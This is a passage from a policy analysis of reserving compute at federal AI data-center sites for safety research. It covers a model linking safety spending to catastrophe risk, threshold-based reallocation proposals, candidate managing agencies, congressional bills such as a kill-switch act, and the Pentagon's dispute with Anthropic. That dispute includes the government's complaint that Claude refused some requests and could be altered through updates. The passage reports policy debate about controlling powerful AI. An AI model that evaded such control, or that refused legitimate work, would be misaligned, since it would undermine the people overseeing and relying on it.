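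The model also favors early spending because it assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. In the model, a company learns as much from a 10 percent share in the first month as from a 10 percent share 18 months later, when it has eight times as many chips. If larger amounts of compute allow better experiments, waiting does less harm. Gan shows that when the part of learning that uses compute grows with the square root of the amount, the growth of compute no longer favors early spending, though the greater value of early knowledge still does.

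Construction time also matters for a federal site. The Paducah campus is due to be finished in 2031. If the 18 months Gan describes begin before then, the compute reserved there will not be ready for the months when it would have done the most good.

### The assumptions behind the catastrophe figures

The drop from 75 to 51 percent is not a forecast, because it rests on figures the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example": a 75 percent risk, an 18-month period, and a lower risk of 40 percent under stricter regulation. Gan attributed the 40 percent to a 12-month pause at the beginning and worked backward to find how productive safety research would have to be. Gan acknowledges that this interpretation makes the research productive.

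If safety research is less productive than assumed, the benefits shrink quickly. At half the assumed productivity, with the underlying dangers unchanged, the model gives a 93.5 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Raising the safety share to 14.5 percent for the whole period lowers that only to 88.4 percent. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the same increase lowers the chance from 97.9 to 96.8 percent.

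The main results also assume that the danger ends once AI reaches the final level of capability, perhaps because systems still under control by then can help with later ones. When Gan instead assumes the danger continues at full strength, the chance of catastrophe stays above 99 percent even with the extra safety research. The 51 percent therefore depends heavily on what happens after the 18 months, though an optimist about later AI could dismiss the result above 99 percent.

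Gan models only one company. Competition is represented only by the 12-month limit on delay, so a competitor can't speed up when the regulated company slows down. The regulated company has no profit motive, and the regulator can see and enforce exactly how it uses its compute, so the company can't relabel ordinary research as safety work, which is one of the main worries about a set-aside. Gan does consider safety research that also makes models more capable, and finds that not knowing about this effect in advance does more harm than any other kind of ignorance when the regulator must commit to a fixed percentage.

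The model also doesn't include a land lease. In the 5-gigawatt example, a 5 percent set-aside at the federal site would raise the company's safety share by one percentage point if it were entirely additional. Raising the share from Gan's starting 5 percent to 6 percent would increase the speed of learning by about 5 percent, compared with 36 percent if the share rose to 14.8 percent. To match the larger increase, the lease would have to reserve almost half of the site. So even if every assumption in the model were right, the drop from 75 to 51 percent would be very little evidence of what a set-aside at one site could achieve.

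### Waiting for a risk threshold

IFP would reallocate compute only if AI research became dangerous enough. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. IFP's response, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), proposes that officials first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff into serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer or helping society withstand what those models can do.

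IFP does not think AI research is automated enough to justify this today. It notes that Anthropic's benchmarks suggest faster progress with its recent models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. For now, IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines with the companies on the thresholds, the right balance between capability and safety research, and how to move compute without ruining the companies commercially. If a threshold were crossed, the government would consider acting but would not be required to.

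The resources would always come from risky capability research, never from customers. Gan's model supports this choice for a company that devotes most of its compute to research, but not in the original example, where research gets 50 percent of the compute and customers can use everything the company frees. IFP's plan also might not increase safety research at all, because a company could do what the government asked by moving its compute into serving more customers.

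If IFP is right that the risks are uncertain, waiting avoids paying for a precaution that may turn out to be unnecessary. IFP wants any early policy to cost little if the danger never appears and to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. An unconditional set-aside does poorly on both counts because it costs money from the day the site opens and applies only to developers who choose federal land, whether or not their customers do anything risky.

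But waiting could also do harm. In Gan's model, safety research does the most good near the start of the period, which begins when AI can fully automate coding. If officials set the threshold too high, or took six months to act on it, they would give up much of the benefit. The two approaches fit together better if the threshold is reached no later than the start of that period.

Safety researchers might be able to use reallocated compute quickly if AI systems did much of the work. In an experiment that IFP cites, Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The experiment covered only one problem, and progress on many others is harder to measure.

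IFP also suggests that the government pay for some of this work directly. It proposes that CAISI contract with AI companies for priority research, for example by subsidizing compute for alignment teams. It wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year. At $10 million per megawatt, that entire budget would buy 8.4 megawatts, about a sixth of the 50 megawatts that a 5 percent set-aside at a 1-gigawatt site would provide.

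A lease could combine a small permanent set-aside with IFP's condition, for instance by reserving 1 percent of the site in ordinary years and 10 percent after a threshold is crossed. If the developer expected the higher rate to apply in one year in five, the average would be 2.8 percent, within the 3.3 percent that a one-year head start can support. The 10 percent years would probably cost more than this average implies, because AI companies would want compute most when their models were improving fastest. They would also have a strong reason to dispute that anyone had crossed the threshold.

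## Political record: what the government would take on

A lease that reserved 2 percent of a 1-gigawatt site for outside researchers would give them about 10,000 accelerators, worth roughly $200 million a year. Someone in or near the government would have to decide who uses them. CAISI has the most suitable mandate, but its budget is $10 million a year and it has no permanent director. Congress has debated data centers on federal land and how to control the most powerful AI models throughout 2026, but as of 4 December, none of the main bills appears to reserve compute for safety research.

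### The work of running a reserve

Choosing the projects would take little staff time. The 10,000 accelerators provide about 88 million accelerator-hours a year, enough for 44 projects of 2 million hours each. If one applicant in three succeeds and three reviewers spend a day on each proposal, reviewing would take about 400 working days a year, less than two full-time jobs. Finding reviewers who are neither applicants nor employees of an AI company would be harder, because so few people work on technical AI safety.

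The manager would also have to check who uses the chips. Most researchers would connect from their own universities, and federal officials worry about foreigners using American chips remotely. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese AI developers that rent restricted chips through overseas data centers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A university group with foreign students might need a check on every member, and a six-month check would use up half of a one-year award.

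Companies would worry about their secrets, because reviewers would need to read plans that may describe how an unreleased model works. A Google employee could hardly review a project on an OpenAI model. If the lease required publication, the manager would also have to decide quickly what researchers could withhold.

Auditing the reserved hours mostly means comparing bookings with billing records, but punishing a breach is awkward because only the agency that signed the lease can enforce its terms. Suppose the National Science Foundation chooses the projects at an Army base and the chips arrive six months late. The foundation would have to persuade the Army to act against a tenant that also supplies the base's backup electricity. An automatic remedy, such as 1.25 hours owed for every hour missed, would depend less on the Army's willingness to act.

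### Four possible managers

| Manager | Current mandate | Staff and money | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord agency | Defense or energy, and managing the lease | Real estate and legal staff; the Energy Department also runs supercomputers | May want the compute for itself |
| CAISI | Testing AI models | $10 million a year and an acting director | Informally reports to the White House |
| National Science Foundation | Research in nearly every science | Runs the pilot that gives AI researchers computing time | Outside scientists review proposals, but the White House influences priorities |
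| New independent body | None until a law or lease creates one | None yet | Depends on who appoints and pays it |

CAISI knows the most about advanced models, but it has lost two directors since April. The administration fired the first within days of hiring him, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The head of its parent institute is now acting director. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its British counterpart has about eight times its budget. If managing the reserve cost 5 percent of what the compute is worth, the bill would be $10 million, as much as CAISI now spends in total.

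CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House planned to bring in three of the center's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political appointees will soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others expect the move to bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Either could be right, but a researcher whose results embarrassed the administration would have reason to worry about getting another award.

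The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that in September Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official writing.

Congress may write the center into law. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would do so and authorize $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that amount insufficient. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many top technical experts the center could hire, and managing a reserve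 would require more of them.

CAISI already gets help from the industry. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money. Neither is improper, and a small agency could do little without such help. But CAISI would find it harder to penalize a company whose staff and tools it needed.

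The National Science Foundation has more experience distributing computing time. In September it launched a center to widen researchers' access to compute, as Kelley reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to make the foundation's AI computing pilot permanent. But the foundation supports every kind of science, and it would need advice on which safety projects matter and how to protect an unreleased model.

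The landlord agency can enforce the lease, but it has other uses for the compute. The Energy Department is better placed than the Army to choose the research, since it already runs open competitions for supercomputer time. At an Army site, the officers who choose the research might also be customers for the tenant's AI.

An independent body could avoid some of these conflicts. The FRONTIER Act, a leading House bill on powerful models, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security who could license independent organizations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* One of those organizations could audit the reserve, but it would be less independent if the tenant chose and paid it, or if the under secretary could easily withdraw its license.

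It is probably best for now to divide the work. The National Science Foundation could run the competition, CAISI could advise on access to models, an outside auditor could check the hours, and the landlord could enforce the lease. These four organizations would have to cooperate, so the lease would have to specify who decides when they disagree.

### A limited bargain or a step toward control

Supporters of a set-aside can describe it as a limited trade in which a company gives up a little compute in exchange for public land and otherwise runs its business as before. The public would also gain people who understand advanced AI and do not work for the companies that sell it. Obernolte makes a similar case for public computers, warning that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. A few dozen university projects a year would train many such people,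 though AI companies might then hire the best of them.

Critics from more than one side have raised concerns. Some fear that officials will favor friendly companies or steer researchers away from embarrassing topics. Others fear that the government will come to depend on the companies it oversees. There is already some evidence of such dependence. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, in a legal filing supporting xAI's effort to avoid permitting rules, called the continued operation of the company's Grok model "a matter of paramount national security." An agency that receives part of a data center's compute might defend the data center in the same way.

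A set-aside could also make the government look like a sponsor of unpopular data centers. In a September poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast," according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Opponents of a data center on a local base may see safety research as a way to make the project respectable. That criticism would have some merit if the amount of reserved compute were tiny or the company used it for work it was already doing.

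Some writers on AI governance expect "soft nationalization," in which national security worries lead the government to acquire one narrow power over AI companies after another. It might start by requiring reports on large training runs, then station officials inside companies, and later require its approval before training or demand seats on company boards. The owners would keep their shares but make fewer of the important decisions. These writers think an outright takeover is unlikely because the companies are enormous and American officials generally prefer private competition.

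A set-aside fits this account in one respect, because the government would influence how a company uses some of its chips. The government would also gain auditors and usage records, which would make it easier to demand more when the lease came up for renewal. But the company accepts the duty to reserve compute when it chooses federal land, and that duty covers one site and ends with the lease. If the manager serves outside researchers, the government gains no say over which models the company trains or sells.

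Government control can also shrink. Biden's 2025 order gave federal researchers a role in evaluating tenants' models, but Trump revoked the order within seven months.

The federal government took or considered much larger steps in 2026. The administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. At the Paducah project's cost per gigawatt, that would pay for about 0.8 gigawatts, or about 40 times the 20 megawatts in this example. The Army's plan to take part of its tenants' compute for weapons and planning also fits the account better than a research reserve does, because the military would come to rely on the companies. A research reserve could become a real step toward government control if the lease let officials move the chips to military work in an emergency, so researchers and companies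 would both have reason to oppose such a clause.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration's dispute with Anthropic makes the fear of selective treatment easier to judge. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful uses," while Anthropic objected to their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. He issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March, basing it on two laws. The decision allows the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of its contractors' work.

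The government says it acted to protect national security. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it said in court that Claude had declined some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had warned that its terms of use ruled out a possible operation. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation. They also argued that Anthropic could manipulate its software, and the court noted that the company had trained the model and could in theory send it updates.

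Anthropic says the government punished it for disagreeing. In August a federal court in California agreed, ruling that the decision under one of the laws was invalid and unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision under the other law by two votes to one and rejected Anthropic's free speech claim. The majority did not dispute that the company had meant no harm, but read the law as requiring only a reasonable concern about risk. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

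Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Varona reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, pointing out that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before the required review was complete. The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The full court does not appear to have decided.

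Because the courts disagreed, it is hard to call this a proven case of favoritism. But it shows that a department can shut out a company after a quarrel over safety limits, and that judges may require only that the department's reasons be reasonable. The same department would be the landlord at every Army and Air Force site. The ban may not apply to land leases, since a landlord is not buying software. Taking rent in the form of compute looks more like a military purchase, though, and a cautious developer might refuse to rent space to Anthropic.

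The dispute also matters for choosing research topics. Both sides say they want AI to be reliable, but the Pentagon treated Claude's refusals as a danger, while Anthropic treats some refusals as a safeguard. A researcher might reasonably want to study when a model should refuse an order. If a military landlord controlled the reserve, it could reject that project and approve one that made models more obedient, even though both projects would count as alignment research. This is a strong reason to let outside scientists choose the projects, and to put rules in the lease, before anyone bids, for when a company or researcher can be excluded.

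### What Congress has proposed

This year, Representative Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, proposed amending a defense spending bill to prohibit AI data centers on all federal land, including military bases. Republicans on the committee rejected the amendment, and she later introduced it as a separate bill. The House Armed Services Committee also rejected data center amendments to the annual defense policy bill (Picon and Davidson, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*, 2026).

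Milder conditions did better. According to Picon's *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (2026), the policy bill came to include the proposed ban on Chinese components at data centers on bases, and the House spending bill came to require scrutiny of such projects. Neither provision is law yet. Negotiators were still working on the final policy bill when the House committee's chairman discussed it in Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. A set-aside could have gone into either bill, but nobody appears to have proposed one.

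The main bills on advanced AI deal with models rather than federal land, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and other summaries.

| Proposal | Backers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
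| AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists |
| Senate draft | Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Make companies design against catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe models |
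| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | Require tests and independent evaluation, and let the government block dangerous models |
| AI research computing bill | Obernolte | Make the National Science Foundation's computing pilot permanent |

None of these appears to reserve private compute for safety research. The last comes closest, because Obernolte says the shared computers would help researchers develop "safe and trustworthy AI," but it takes nothing from companies and also covers other AI research.

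The bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety stalled in September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). One dispute was over who should run the safety tests, as Stan explained in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Congress would have to settle much the same question before naming a manager for reserved compute.

Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, although the company had said in June that states should keep their full authority unless a strong federal law replaced it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. An expert at the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft's publication suggests that at least one company would accept binding duties to test its models. Giving up compute would be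 a greater burden, and Anthropic does not seem to have offered to do so.

### The accord and the elections

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. They agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, but the accord is voluntary and the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. The auditors could perhaps check reserved hours too. The companies could add a voluntary compute pledge, though OpenAI's experience with its 20 percent promise suggests that a pledge without yearly amounts would be worth little.

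Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group has 120 days from early October to recommend what role the government should play in oversight, according to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026), a Russian report that cites The Wall Street Journal. Its recommendations should arrive around the end of January 2027, after bids for the Army's nine bases close on 18 January. Any advice to reserve compute would therefore come too late for the bidding documents unless the Army changed them.

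The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto by Trump, who has called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax," takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to pass most bills, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

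Democrats have not agreed on a plan either. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special committee on AI, but some incoming House committee leaders oppose a similar panel because it would take work away from them. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* lists data center rules, safety standards and more research as possible priorities. A set-aside would involve all three, but it could divide its supporters, because members who want to ban data centers on public land would be voting for a bargain that assumes the data centers get built.

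Cruz, a Texas Republican, hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A small trial at one site would be easier for these lawmakers to support than a national rule, and Congress could include it in the annual defense bill.

Trump and Democrats can agree on conditions for data centers when the subject is electricity. On 3 December he signed a bipartisan bill that speeds up permits, limits lawsuits against projects, and requires new data centers to plan to pay for the extra power they need or build their own supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. Voters' worries about their electricity bills gave both parties a reason to support that condition, but compute for alignment research has no comparable group of voters behind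 it.

The law may still make a set-aside more affordable. Leasing federal land usually requires a federal environmental review, which many private sites avoid, so faster reviews should help federal sites more. If a federal site's time advantage grew from six months to twelve, the largest set-aside its lease could include would rise from 1.7 to 3.3 percent in the earlier estimate. But Congress has given developers the faster reviews without requiring any compute, so a future bill could not offer the same speedup in return for a set-aside.
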